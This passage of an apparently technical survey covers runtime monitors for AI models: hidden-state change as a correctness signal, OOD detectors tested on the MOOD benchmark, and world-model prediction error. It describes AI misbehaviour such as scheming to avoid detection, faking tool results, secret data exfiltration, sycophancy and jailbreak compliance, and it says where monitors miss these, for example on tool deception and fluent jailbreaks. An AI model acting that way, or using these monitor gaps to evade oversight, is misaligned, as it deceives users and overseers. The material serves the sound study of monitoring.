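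Even the methods with the strongest results would detect wrong answers poorly. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of right answers, StALT detects 7% to 43% of wrong ones, depending on the reasoning model and benchmark.

Without the layer weights, the direction of the signal depends on the model. Unweighted across-token change, averaged over all layers, had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.82 on GSM8K with the three Qwen3 models. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a non-reasoning model trained for mathematics, the AUROC was 0.33, so right answers usually came with less change than wrong ones.

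Furuya and Tanimura's case that the signal lies in the size of the movement instead of its direction is weaker than it looks. They base it on scores that use cosine similarity, which did much worse on the Qwen3 models. But on GSM8K, cosine similarity between neighbouring tokens had an AUROC of 0.16 to 0.19. Since similarity is low when the change is large, the matching cosine distance would score 0.81 to 0.84, as high as StALT. On MATH-500, it would reach only 0.64 to 0.67, below StALT's 0.69 to 0.78.

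### When accuracy rises and StALT falls

To test whether StALT tracks the amount of reasoning a model does, Furuya and Tanimura compared versions and settings of Qwen3-4B on 472 maths problems with whole-number answers. Both StALT and accuracy were higher in the version trained for reasoning than in the base model, and higher still when that version's thinking mode was on.

On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, StALT was highest with thinking mode off. Switching it on raised accuracy substantially and nearly tripled the length of the output, but StALT dropped back to the base model's level. The researchers suggest that the longer traces contain many tokens in which the model recalls facts and compares options, and that these lower the average.

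Including a worked solution in the prompt had a similar effect on the maths problems. As the model received more of the solution, it was right more often, but StALT fell among both right and wrong answers. The overall average understated this fall because right answers, which have higher StALT, made up a growing share of the total.

Fine-tuning on worked solutions also lowered StALT steadily while accuracy improved slightly, so a StALT threshold, too, would need resetting after retraining.

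### Two traces that reverse the ranking

Traces that reach wrong answers can accumulate more change in total, while traces that reach right answers change more per step. For example, trace A reaches a right answer in 4 moves of 3 units, all in one direction, for a total of 12 units. Trace B reaches a wrong answer in 8 moves of 2 units, alternating forwards and back, for a total of 16.

| Trace | Sum of moves | Mean move | Distance from start to end |
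| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| B | 16 | 2 | 0 |

Summing the change across steps ranks B higher, and averaging it ranks A higher. If A ends in a right answer and B in a wrong one, the example matches both sets of results, because the wrong answer has more cumulative change, while the right answer has more change per step and more net change.

Total movement equals the mean movement per step multiplied by the number of steps. If wrong traces move 20% less at each step but take 50% more steps, their total movement is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times that of right traces.

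This is probably the main reason the two studies appear to disagree, but they also differ in ways the example leaves out. One is that averaging over segments removes fast movement. A state that alternates between 0 and 2 at every token has an across-token change of 2, but its average over any 500 tokens is 1, so the segment averages don't move. StALT would count all of the token-to-token movement, which cumulative change would miss.

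The choice of layers matters as well. Vilas and colleagues weighted every layer equally, while StALT in effect picks one layer per token. On the Qwen3 models, this difference doesn't explain why larger change went with right answers, since unweighted across-token change was also larger for them. On other models, the weighting alone reversed the relationship, raising the AUROC from 0.33 to 0.59 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K and from 0.42 to 0.60 for gpt-oss-20b on GPQA Diamond.

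Neither group computed the other's scores on its own traces. Doing so would be an easy way to check how much of the disagreement comes from adding instead of averaging.

### Length as a hidden cause

Wrong traces tend to be longer, and each of the scores from *Tracing the Traces* depends on length regardless of the trace's content. Cumulative change gains a term with every segment. Vilas and colleagues divide net change by the number of segments to control for length, but this builds length into the score. If two traces have the same net change, the one with twice as many segments scores half as much.

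Aligned change is an average, but it still tends to fall as traces get longer. Suppose a trace takes m steps of equal length, all at right angles to one another. Unrelated directions are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. The cosine similarity between each step and the overall displacement is then 1/√m, which is 0.5 for 4 steps and 0.25 for 16.

Vilas and colleagues report no AUROC for length. They conclude that length is an unreliable guide because choosing the shortest of five answers to each problem lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on average compared with a majority vote. But that test compares answers to the same problem, while their AUROCs pool traces from different problems, and hard problems can produce both longer traces and more errors.

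Another of their tests partly controls for length. They scored unfinished traces every 500 tokens, and AUROCs above 0.6 appeared within the first 4,000 tokens. Traces still running at a checkpoint all have the same number of segments, so length can't separate them. The signal was weaker than on full traces, perhaps because length contributed less or because less of the reasoning had happened yet.

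Trace length alone can strongly predict whether an answer is correct. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), length had an AUROC for correctness of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended maths and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Scores that seem unrelated to length can still depend on it. Counting hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807 with Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but this fell to 0.474 after the researchers removed the part of the score that length could predict.

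Researchers disagree about which models this applies to. Apple researchers report in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2026) that training a model to reason fundamentally changes the link between length and accuracy. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* found no such difference on MATH-500, with a mean AUROC of 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for the others. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that the link also varies among reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 93% for fairly short traces and fell to 44% for the longest tenth, whereas an unusually long trace from Qwen3 did not signal failure. However, length did predict errors on the same benchmark for Furuya and Tanimura's three Qwen3 models, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.78.

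### What remains after correcting for length

Correcting for length can reverse a result. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) measures a trace's directness by dividing the distance from start to end by the total distance travelled. Trace A scores 1 and Trace B scores 0. The paper compares directness with problem difficulty, using six reasoning models and 500 problems in each of three areas.

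In competitive programming, harder problems had much less direct paths, with a median correlation of −0.73 between difficulty and directness. The researchers then used a regression to predict directness from the logarithm of trace length, and kept only the part of directness that length didn't explain. The correlation became +0.41, so traces on harder problems were more direct than their length predicted. The corrected correlation was much weaker in mathematics (+0.05) and moderate in logic puzzles (+0.26). These figures concern difficulty, not correctness, but directness is closely related to aligned change, so correcting for length could shift the aligned-change results in the same way.

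StALT divides by the number of tokens, so it doesn't automatically grow with length. It could still correlate with length if long traces contain more low-movement text. Furuya and Tanimura therefore compared right and wrong answers of similar length, and StALT still separated them. This is evidence that StALT provides information that token count doesn't, but they tested only Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 and used coarse length groups.

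To test other scores with length controlled, *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) divided answers from three reasoning models on four benchmarks into ten groups by length and computed AUROC within each group. The AUROC for length fell from 68.6% to 52.4%, close to chance, which confirms that the groups were narrow enough. One uncertainty score, TokUR, lost 9.4 percentage points, while average entropy over the trace lost only 1.5. The paper's own score, which multiplies that entropy by a measure of how closely a hidden state aligns with directions for doubt and certainty, fell 1.8 points from 71.1%, so hidden states can carry information about correctness beyond length. None of the scores tested measured the size of hidden-state change.

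Comparing traces of equal length doesn't remove every effect of difficulty. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) points out that a predictor that pools different questions may learn which questions are hard instead of which reasoning is good. Comparing right and wrong traces for the same question avoids this. For a runtime monitor, a warning that a question is hard is still useful, but it doesn't show that this particular attempt went wrong.

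### Position in the text

A token's position can mislead a detector in the same way as total length. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that the model's confidence in its tokens is generally more informative about correctness near the end of a trace, even when every window contains 64 tokens. Furuya and Tanimura likewise saw the largest gap in across-token change towards the end. A score from the middle of one trace is therefore not comparable with a score from the end of another.

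The clearest demonstration comes from models that describe images. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (October 2026) tested seven methods for detecting objects that a caption mentions but the image doesn't contain. These errors tend to come late in a caption, and a baseline that used only the word's position had an average AUROC of 79.7% across six models, compared with 81.3% for the best method.

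Chen and colleagues then showed that some methods relied on an object's position in the caption as a shortcut. They deleted the sentences before an object, which moved it earlier, and compared the effect with replacing those sentences with uninformative text. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 93% and 98% of the fall in scores for two methods based on attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on other tokens. These two methods kept most of their performance even when the image was replaced with a blank grey one. When the model was asked to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, so that errors came earlier, both methods fell to near chance.

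These detectors measure attention and similarity, not the size of hidden-state change, so the result doesn't show that StALT or cumulative change has the same flaw. But a detector can evidently score well on a standard benchmark while tracking little more than position, and a change in the user's instructions can make it fail. Results for hidden-state change should therefore include a position-only baseline, which takes almost no compute to run.

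### Why "large change means danger" fails as a fixed rule

An alarm that fires on large values would tend to flag wrong answers if it used cumulative change, whose mean AUROC for identifying them was 0.74. The same alarm would tend to flag right answers if it used StALT. On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, StALT's AUROC was 0.84 for identifying right answers, which means it would be 0.16 for identifying wrong ones.

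Fitting the direction to labelled answers solves this problem for a known task. Vilas and colleagues set their thresholds on 30% of each benchmark and tested them on the rest. But a monitor for unforeseen inputs has no labelled answers to those inputs, and the direction found on one model or formula may not hold for another. Flagging both unusually high and unusually low values, as LCF does, avoids having to choose a direction, but it causes extra false alarms, because in the StALT example the highest values belong mostly to right answers.

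Both groups tested for correctness, not novelty, so their AUROCs don't show whether hidden-state change would rise or fall on an unfamiliar input. In the earlier Llama2-7B experiments, the hidden state moved further between late layers on unfamiliar maths problems. A large change might therefore occur with an unfamiliar problem, a right answer, or both.

The benchmarks also give every error the same weight, so they provide no evidence about high-stakes inputs. Neither group tested traces that someone had written or altered to influence the score. Adding filler to a trace could raise its cumulative change and lower its StALT without altering the answer. Furuya and Tanimura recommend StALT as a tool for analysing models and warn against using it as a criterion for deployment.

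## Unforeseen misbehaviour in chat models: density and perplexity detectors

Density and perplexity detectors learn only from ordinary conversations and flag anything unusual, so they don't need labelled examples of misbehaviour and might catch kinds that nobody has foreseen. But many unusual conversations are harmless, so these detectors can also raise false alarms.

The broadest test of density and perplexity detectors on chat models is MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark that Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*.

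### Fitting a Gaussian to hidden states

The standard density-based detector takes four steps:

1. Run a model on many ordinary conversations and keep one hidden state h from each, often the one at the last token.
2. Compute the mean state, μ.
3. Compute the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each entry varies and how each pair of entries varies together.
4. Score a new state by its Mahalanobis distance, D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

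The average state μ and the covariance Σ define a Gaussian distribution with density q. Since −ln q(h) equals D²/2 plus a constant, a larger distance D always means a lower density.

In a two-dimensional example, let μ be (0, 0), let each entry have variance 5, and let their covariance be 4. The entries tend to rise and fall together. The variance is 9 along the diagonal where they are equal and 1 along the diagonal where one is the negative of the other.

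| New state | Length of the shift | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (6, 6) | 8.5 | √(72/9) = 2.8 |
| (3, −3) | 4.2 | √(18/1) = 4.2 |

The second state has moved half as far but scores higher, because ordinary states hardly vary in that direction. Checking the entries one at a time would miss this, since each is only 1.3 standard deviations from its mean.

With thousands of dimensions, ordinary variation can hide an anomaly like this. If states have 4,096 entries and follow a Gaussian, D² averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91. A state that is 10 standard deviations off in one direction adds only about 100 to D². It would have to be nearly 15 standard deviations off to reach the 99th percentile of ordinary states.

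The fit also needs a lot of data. A covariance matrix for 4,096 entries contains 8.4 million separate numbers, and it has no inverse unless there are more examples than entries. A common fix is to add a small constant to the matrix's diagonal before inverting, as *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) does for its Mahalanobis baseline. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, a density detector applied to hidden-state change, works with 200 examples because its final matrix has only one row per layer.

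### Perplexity, and how averaging hides odd tokens

A perplexity detector flags text that a language model predicts poorly. For MOOD, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on both the user's and the assistant's messages in safe conversations, then used the model's average perplexity per token as the score.

Averaging works well when unusual tokens occur throughout the text. Suppose an ordinary conversation of 1,000 tokens averages 3 bits of surprisal per token, a perplexity of 8. If the assistant flatters the user throughout and 200 tokens carry 6 bits each, the average rises to 3.6 bits and the perplexity to 12.1. If the assistant misuses a tool and only 10 tokens are unusual, at 15 bits each, the average is 3.12 bits and the perplexity 8.7. A harmless conversation with slightly technical vocabulary could easily score higher. When Feng and colleagues plotted perplexity token by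 token, many tokens stood out in a flattering reply, but very few did in a conversation where the user asked for a pizza and the assistant called a mortgage calculator.

Harmless text can also be hard to predict. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) gives technical documentation, multilingual text and specialist jargon as examples. Perplexity filters can miss fluent attacks. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), one filter flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak attempts at any of five thresholds, although 346 of the attempts succeeded.

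Comparing two models removes some of the noise. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) divide a text's probability under the original model by its probability under a version fine-tuned on ordinary data. The logarithm of this ratio, in bits, is the surprisal under the fine-tuned model minus the surprisal under the original. A rare word has high surprisal under both models, so most of its effect cancels out.

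One test used newsgroup posts as ordinary data and sentences from film reviews as unfamiliar data. With Llama-2 7B, raw probability had an AUROC of 0.008 because the film reviews almost always scored as more ordinary than the newsgroup posts. Much of this is probably due to length, since the review sentences are short and every extra token lowers the probability of a whole text. The ratio between the fine-tuned and base models' probabilities reached an AUROC of 1.000. MOOD's perplexity detector uses only the fine-tuned model, so the ratio might improve on its results.

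### How MOOD makes known failures unforeseen

Developers train guard models on large collections of known failures. To test such a model on unforeseen misbehaviour, researchers would first have to find a kind missing from its training data, and developers would probably then use what they found to train the next version.

Feng and colleagues got round this by training their own monitors on deliberately restricted data. Their guard models learned from 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, with none of seven well-known kinds of misbehaviour included on purpose:

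- Jailbreaks: the assistant complies with a harmful request in disguise, for example one written in a simple cipher.
- Tool deception, missing tools: the assistant pretends that a tool exists, or reports success after a tool returned an error.
- Tool deception, hidden calls: the assistant secretly uses a tool, for example to email the user's data to a stranger.
- Insecure code: the assistant answers a programming question with code that contains a security flaw.
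- Scheming: the assistant's written reasoning plans harm and how to avoid detection.
- Extreme sycophancy: the assistant flatters the user and agrees with everything.
- Controlling: the assistant subtly steers the user towards harmful behaviour.

The last three use the same kinds of prompts as the training data, so only the replies are unusual. The underlying language models' original training text may have described all seven, but the researchers argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mostly during later training, which the researchers controlled.

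Feng and colleagues also used a language model to check whether the guard models' training conversations contained the property that defines each test set. For most test sets, it flagged about 1% of the conversations or fewer, but it flagged 2.9% for jailbreaks and 7.8% for controlling replies. They attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the checker. If some are real, controlling replies are the least novel of the seven test sets.

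Each monitor's threshold is set to flag 1% of 2,160 harmless conversations of the familiar kind, so it depends on about 22 conversations. The main score is recall on each kind of misbehaviour. This fits the argument in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a runtime monitor should catch wrong outputs, whether or not the inputs are novel.

To combine the detectors, the researchers add λ times the OOD score to the guard model's score. They choose the largest λ that doesn't lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so no example of the seven new kinds influences the choice.

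### What the detectors added

The table gives recall in per cent for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters.

| Conversations | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Tool deception, missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
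| Tool deception, hidden calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Published average | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Average of the seven new kinds | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

The published average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, on which every monitor does well. Averaging only the seven new kinds lowers all the figures by six to eight points and raises the gain from adding both detectors from 6.9 points to 7.9.

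That gain comes almost entirely from jailbreaks, scheming, sycophancy and controlling replies. The combined monitor is close to useless on insecure code and tool deception. A monitor that flagged conversations at random would catch 1% of each kind at this threshold, so the guard model's 0.0% on insecure code means it rated the code safer than ordinary harmless conversations. Feng and colleagues suggest that the guard model does badly on tool deception because every tool call in its training data succeeded and was labelled "safe", so it learned that tool calls are safe.

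Mahalanobis distance did best on these hard cases, but adding perplexity cancelled most of the benefit, reducing recall on hidden tool calls from 8.5% to 2.2%. A single combined score includes the weaker detector's output even where that output adds no useful information.

The performance of Mahalanobis distance depended heavily on the choice of hidden state. The figures above use the last token's state in the fine-tuned guard model. Taking that state from the original Gemma model instead gave a published average of only 39.4%, barely above the guard model alone. Averaging the guard model's states over all tokens gave 39.3%. The Gemma result is discouraging for a monitor meant to reuse the states a deployed model already produces, although the deployed chat model might have done better than the original.

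This result also complicates the case *Position* makes against OOD detectors built on supervised classifiers. The paper argues that such classifiers can't be expected to recognize unfamiliar inputs, since a network trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other. A guard model is such a classifier, yet its states made the better detector. The argument may still explain that detector's limits. When Feng and colleagues plotted the states of a larger guard model, familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe, and so did the sycophantic and controlling replies, so the plotted states retained little of what made those replies unusual.

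The gains also depend on how many false alarms the operator allows. At a 0.5% false-positive rate, the OOD detectors added only one or two points to the published average, while at 2%, Mahalanobis distance added 12 points.

### Larger models and broader training data

Feng and colleagues repeated the test with two families of models in three sizes. In the Qwen2.5 family, every monitor improved with size. The guard model alone had a published average of 29.3% with 1.5 billion parameters, 32.0% with 7 billion and 36.0% with 32 billion. Adding both OOD detectors to the smallest guard model raised its average to 36.7%, slightly higher than that of the largest guard model alone, which is about 20 times its size.

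The small combined monitor caught more scheming than the large guard model (43.3% compared with 24.8%) but fewer controlling replies (74.2% compared with 86.3%). It also needs a second fine-tuned model to compute perplexity.

The trend did not hold for the largest Gemma 2 model. The monitor with both detectors rose from 34.8% at 2 billion parameters to 45.7% at 9 billion, then fell to 40.8% at 27 billion, only 0.4 points above the guard model alone. The researchers suspect that the training settings, which they kept the same for every size, didn't suit the largest model. They may be right, but only one model family supports the claim of steady scaling.

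A developer could also train the guard model on more kinds of misbehaviour. In another experiment, the researchers added six of the seven kinds to the training data and tested on the seventh. With Gemma 2 9B, recall on the held-out kind averaged 51.8%, compared with 39.2% from adding both OOD detectors. Recall rose to 81.6% on scheming and 40.7% on hidden tool calls.

Part of the improvement arose because examples of each kind of tool deception help a model recognize the other. The added data helped less with jailbreaks than the detectors did (61.2%, compared with 70.0%), and insecure code stayed at 1.9%. Feng and colleagues did not report results for the two approaches combined, which would show how much OOD detection still adds to a broadly trained guard model.

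### Harmless Swahili

To measure false alarms on harmless novel inputs, the researchers machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and scored them at the same thresholds. The guard model alone flagged none. Adding perplexity raised the rate to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%.

Feng and colleagues reply that developers can add harmless novel inputs to the data used to fit the Gaussian. Adding just 20 safe Swahili conversations cut false alarms on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall on misbehaviour stayed at 44.8%. A commercial chat service would also have far more languages in its data from the start, so the 98.4% partly reflects MOOD's narrow training set.

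A few examples can have such a large effect because they widen the Gaussian. Suppose 2,000 ordinary states have a standard deviation of 0.1 in some direction, and Swahili states lie 10 units away, or 100 standard deviations. Adding 20 Swahili states raises the standard deviation to about 1, so the Swahili states are then only 10 standard deviations away. With N ordinary examples and k new ones at the same point, the new ones can't be more than √(N/k) standard deviations away in that direction, however far away they are in the original units.

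The same widening makes the detector less sensitive to anything else in that direction, including harmful Swahili. Unchanged recall on MOOD doesn't rule this out, because the benchmark contains no harmful Swahili conversations. The guard model would have to recognize those on its own. Its 0% false-positive rate on Swahili doesn't show that it can, because it might rate everything in Swahili as safe.

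The correction also comes after the false alarms. Suppose a service handles a million harmless conversations a day, 5,000 of them in a language missing from its data. At the measured rates, the detector would flag 4,920 of those 5,000, plus 9,950 of the rest. This would continue until someone noticed the cluster, confirmed that it was harmless and refitted the detector, which would cut the 4,920 to 380. Even then, conversations in that language would be flagged at more than seven times the rate of the others.

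A language is an easy case because conversations in it are all unusual in roughly the same way, so 20 examples can represent them. Harmless oddities that each occur only once, such as an invented file format or a private joke, don't provide a set of similar examples to collect. Adding data back in could also let attackers send harmless messages in a strange format, wait for the developer to accept the format as normal, and then use it for an attack.

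An alternative caused far fewer false alarms. The researchers prompted an instruction-following model to rate its certainty about whether each conversation was acceptable, and added that rating to the guard model's score. On Gemma 2 9B, this flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations and raised the published average recall from 38.8% to 41.2%. But the second model has to read the conversation and write a judgement, which takes more compute than calculating a distance.

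### Looking at tokens before averaging them

MOOD's weakest results came from conversations in which only a few tokens reveal the misbehaviour. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer density detector that addresses a similar problem. The usual Mahalanobis method for summaries and translations averages the states of all tokens before measuring distance, which can erase the difference between ordinary and unfamiliar text.

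In the simplest example from *AP-OOD*, an ordinary text has two tokens with states near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while an unfamiliar text has states near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both average to (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average cannot separate them.

AP-OOD learns a set of directions and, for each direction w, takes a weighted average of z·w over a text's tokens, where z is a token's state. Each token's weight is proportional to exp(β z·w), so a larger β gives more weight to tokens that point along w. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the ordinary tokens have z·w of 2 and −2, so the first gets a weight of 0.982 and the weighted average is 1.93. Both unfamiliar tokens have z·w of 0, so their average is 0. The score adds up the squared gaps between a text's averages and those of the ordinary data, and here the gap is 1.93. Setting β to 0 weights all tokens equally, which makes both averages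 0 and, with enough directions, turns the method back into ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar texts each method missed when its threshold was set to flag 5% of ordinary texts. The summarizer and the translator were scored on their outputs. The third model, Pythia-160M, is a small general language model with the same basic design as chat models.

| Model | Perplexity | Mahalanobis on averaged tokens | AP-OOD |
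| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarizer trained on BBC news | 63.2 | 41.5 | 16.3 |
| English–French translator | 77.1 | 84.3 | 70.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 59.3 | 76.1 | 55.8 |

The improvement was larger still on the summarizer's inputs, where the share missed fell from 39.7% with Mahalanobis distance to 4.7%. Perplexity beat Mahalanobis distance for translation but not for summaries. Hofmann and colleagues explain that a sentence has few good translations but many good summaries, so an unexpected word in a summary is weaker evidence that the input was unfamiliar. Chat prompts also have many good replies.

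Most of AP-OOD's advantage disappeared on Pythia-160M. AP-OOD separated 4chan web forum posts from ordinary text with an AUROC of 0.88, but missed 88% of the posts at the 5% threshold. Hofmann and colleagues leave large language models to future work, partly because outsiders rarely know what data those models trained on.

A simpler option is to measure the Mahalanobis distance of each token separately and keep the largest, as *VLA-FAIL* (2026) does for models that control robots. Neither method has published results on MOOD. Tool deception would be the natural test for them, since the averaged version of Mahalanobis distance caught at most 1.3% of it with Gemma 2 9B.

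### Modelling what safe prompts look like

Some researchers drop the guard model altogether. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector, T3, trained on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. Three small embedding models, separate from the chat model, turn each prompt into vectors. T3 then measures how the prompt fits among its neighbours, for example by counting the safe prompts that have it in their immediate neighbourhood. A density model fitted to these measurements on safe prompts gives the final score.

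The results vary widely by type of harm. The table shows the percentage of safe prompts that the stronger general version of T3 flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful prompts.

| Harmful prompts | Safe prompts flagged |
| --- | --- |
| Toxic text and hate speech (six sets) | 2.0–18.6 |
| AdvBench (direct harmful requests) | 17.3 |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4 |
| HarmBench | 58.5 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 68.0 |
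| BeaverTails and XSTest | 87.6 each |

T3 usually did much better than specialized models on toxic text. Google's Perspective API, a commercial toxicity filter, ranged from 10.7% to 51.7% on the same six sets and beat T3 on one of them. But the false-alarm rates on most of the other sets would overwhelm a busy service.

Plain Mahalanobis distance on one of the embedding models did far worse, with an AUROC between 0.22 and 0.54 on the sets in the last five rows, so harmful requests often looked more typical than safe ones. A short, clear request for something dangerous may resemble the average instruction more than a rambling but innocent one does.

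T3 also scored above 0.97 AUROC on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages. Unlike MOOD, this test doesn't measure how the detector treats harmless but novel prompts. It compared harmful prompts in each language with a general collection of safe prompts, not with harmless text in the same language, so a detector that flagged every Hindi prompt could score well on the Hindi part. The near-perfect results on harmful prompts about code and human resources have the same problem, because the safe prompts covered general subjects.

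T3 may also have benefited from information that a live monitor would lack. Two of its four measurements depend on which other prompts are in the test batch. In an ablation that removed those two, the false alarm rate rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35%. If harmful prompts arrive one at a time among thousands of ordinary ones, the two measurements may be much less informative.

On a public collection that pairs a preferred and a rejected reply to the same prompt, T3 and every other method Ganguly and colleagues tried performed at about chance. The two replies often differ by only a few words, and the preferred ones also contain plenty of toxic text. A method that models typical text can't identify bad behaviour that is already common in the "safe" data.

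### The comparison that is missing

MOOD did not test hidden-state change. Its Mahalanobis detector measures only the hidden state at the end of a conversation. This is the usual approach, as *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) notes that Mahalanobis detectors for language-model safety typically use raw hidden states from one layer and one token position.

Subtracting an earlier state could help with the Swahili problem. If writing in Swahili shifts every state by roughly the same amount, subtracting the state before the assistant's reply from the state after it removes that shift. Before-and-after change might raise fewer false alarms on unfamiliar languages while still responding to an unusual reply. The subtraction would also remove anything harmful that stays constant, so it could lower recall on jailbreaks that use the same strange format in both the prompt and the reply.

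The experiment would be cheap, because Feng and colleagues released their data and code. It would keep their guard model, their restricted training data and their 1% threshold, and replace the OOD score with each of the following in turn:

- the plain size of across-layer, across-token and before-and-after change
- the Mahalanobis distance of the before-and-after difference, fitted to safe conversations
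- the Mahalanobis distance of the final state, as in the original test
- perplexity, and the ratio between a fine-tuned and an original model
- the length of the conversation, as a baseline that needs no model

For tool deception, the most informative "before" state would be the one just after the tool returns its result, because honest and deceptive replies diverge after that point. The test would also need harmful Swahili conversations alongside the harmless ones, to show whether a detector that raises few false alarms in an unfamiliar language can still detect harmful conversations in it.

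## Video and robot world models: prediction error as a sign of surprise

A density-based detector compares a hidden state with ordinary data. A detector can instead use a world model, a network that learns to predict what happens next, and compare the state it predicted with the state that followed. If the model has learned how ordinary scenes unfold, a large prediction error might mean that something unfamiliar or physically impossible has happened. Researchers have tested this mostly on video models and simulated robots, where the next observation soon shows whether the prediction was right.

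### Predictive coding

The best-known theory of perception built on prediction error comes from neuroscience. *Predictive Coding* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2022) describes a hierarchy of levels in the brain, where each level predicts the activity of the level immediately below and the prediction error passes upwards. A 1999 simulation by Rao and Ballard made the theory influential by reproducing some puzzling responses of visual neurons. Certain neurons fire at a short bar but not at one that extends well beyond the part of the image they respond to. In the simulation, higher levels predict that a bar will continue, so a bar that stops short causes an error.

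Let v(l) be the activity at level l, counting upwards from the senses, and let f turn the activity at one level into a prediction for the level below. The error at level l and the total error are

e(l) = v(l) − f(v(l+1))

F = ½ × Σ ‖e(l)‖²

To perceive something, the network holds the sensory input fixed and adjusts the other levels until F stops falling. The activity at level l moves in the direction

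−e(l) + Jᵀe(l−1)

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the prediction that level l sends down. The first term pulls the activity towards what the level above predicted, and the second pulls it towards whatever would better explain the level below. Learning reduces the same F by adjusting the connections, which happens more slowly.

Suppose the input is 10, the middle level has activity v and predicts an input of 2v, and the top level predicts that v is 3. If v starts at 3, the prediction for the input is 6, the error is 4 and F is 8. Then v settles at 4.6, which leaves an error of 0.8 at the input and 1.6 at the middle level, and F falls to 1.6.

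In this example the middle level's state changed by 1.6, which equals the error that remains there. The two match because the level started at its predicted value and the prediction stayed fixed. In such a network, hidden-state change during settling is a prediction error. This equality doesn't apply to the language and image models of the earlier sections, which compute each layer once per pass and so don't settle.

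A large error does not necessarily mean surprise in the everyday sense, even in a predictive-coding network. Rosenbaum (2021), in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, calculated the errors in a 19-layer image classifier. The equations run in the opposite direction, from the image to the label, and the network receives both. Under a common simplification, the error at each unit settles at the gradient of the loss, which measures how strongly a small change in that unit would affect the loss.

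For a picture of a triceratops with the label "triceratops", the errors were largest at the pixels that showed the animal. The animal was not surprising, but the score depended most on those pixels. When Rosenbaum gave the network the label "bald eagle" for a picture it had confidently classified as a carousel, the total error became much larger. The total therefore responded to a mismatch, but the location of the errors was a poor guide to what was unexpected. The evidence comes from a handful of images, and the network had learned by ordinary backpropagation.

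### Change as the error of a model that predicts no change

An early method for compressing video subtracts the previous frame from the new one and sends only the difference. Millidge and colleagues point out that this amounts to predicting that the new frame will be the same as the old one. Likewise, the change in a hidden state from one moment to the next is the prediction error of a model that always predicts no change.

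A world model replaces that fixed guess with a learned one. An encoder turns the latest frames into a hidden state z(t), often called a latent state. A predictor takes the states so far and, for a robot, the action it is about to perform, and outputs a guess ẑ(t+1). When the next frame arrives, the encoder turns it into z(t+1). A monitor can then compute two numbers:

- Change: ‖z(t+1) − z(t)‖
- Prediction error: ‖z(t+1) − ẑ(t+1)‖

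In the table, the hidden state is a single number that records a ball's position.

| Scene | Before | Predicted | Observed | Change | Prediction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast ball moves as expected | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Fast ball freezes in mid-air | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Resting ball stays put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resting ball jumps | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The two measures agree only for the resting ball, where the model predicts no movement. They give opposite results for the moving ball, where prediction error is more useful.

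That advantage depends on good predictions. No model could predict in detail how a screen will flicker or how leaves will move in the wind, so these can cause large errors every second even when nothing unusual is happening.

### The same fall above a platform and a gap

*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tests whether prediction error identifies impossible events. It uses V-JEPA2, a video model from Meta that learns by predicting hidden states instead of pixels.

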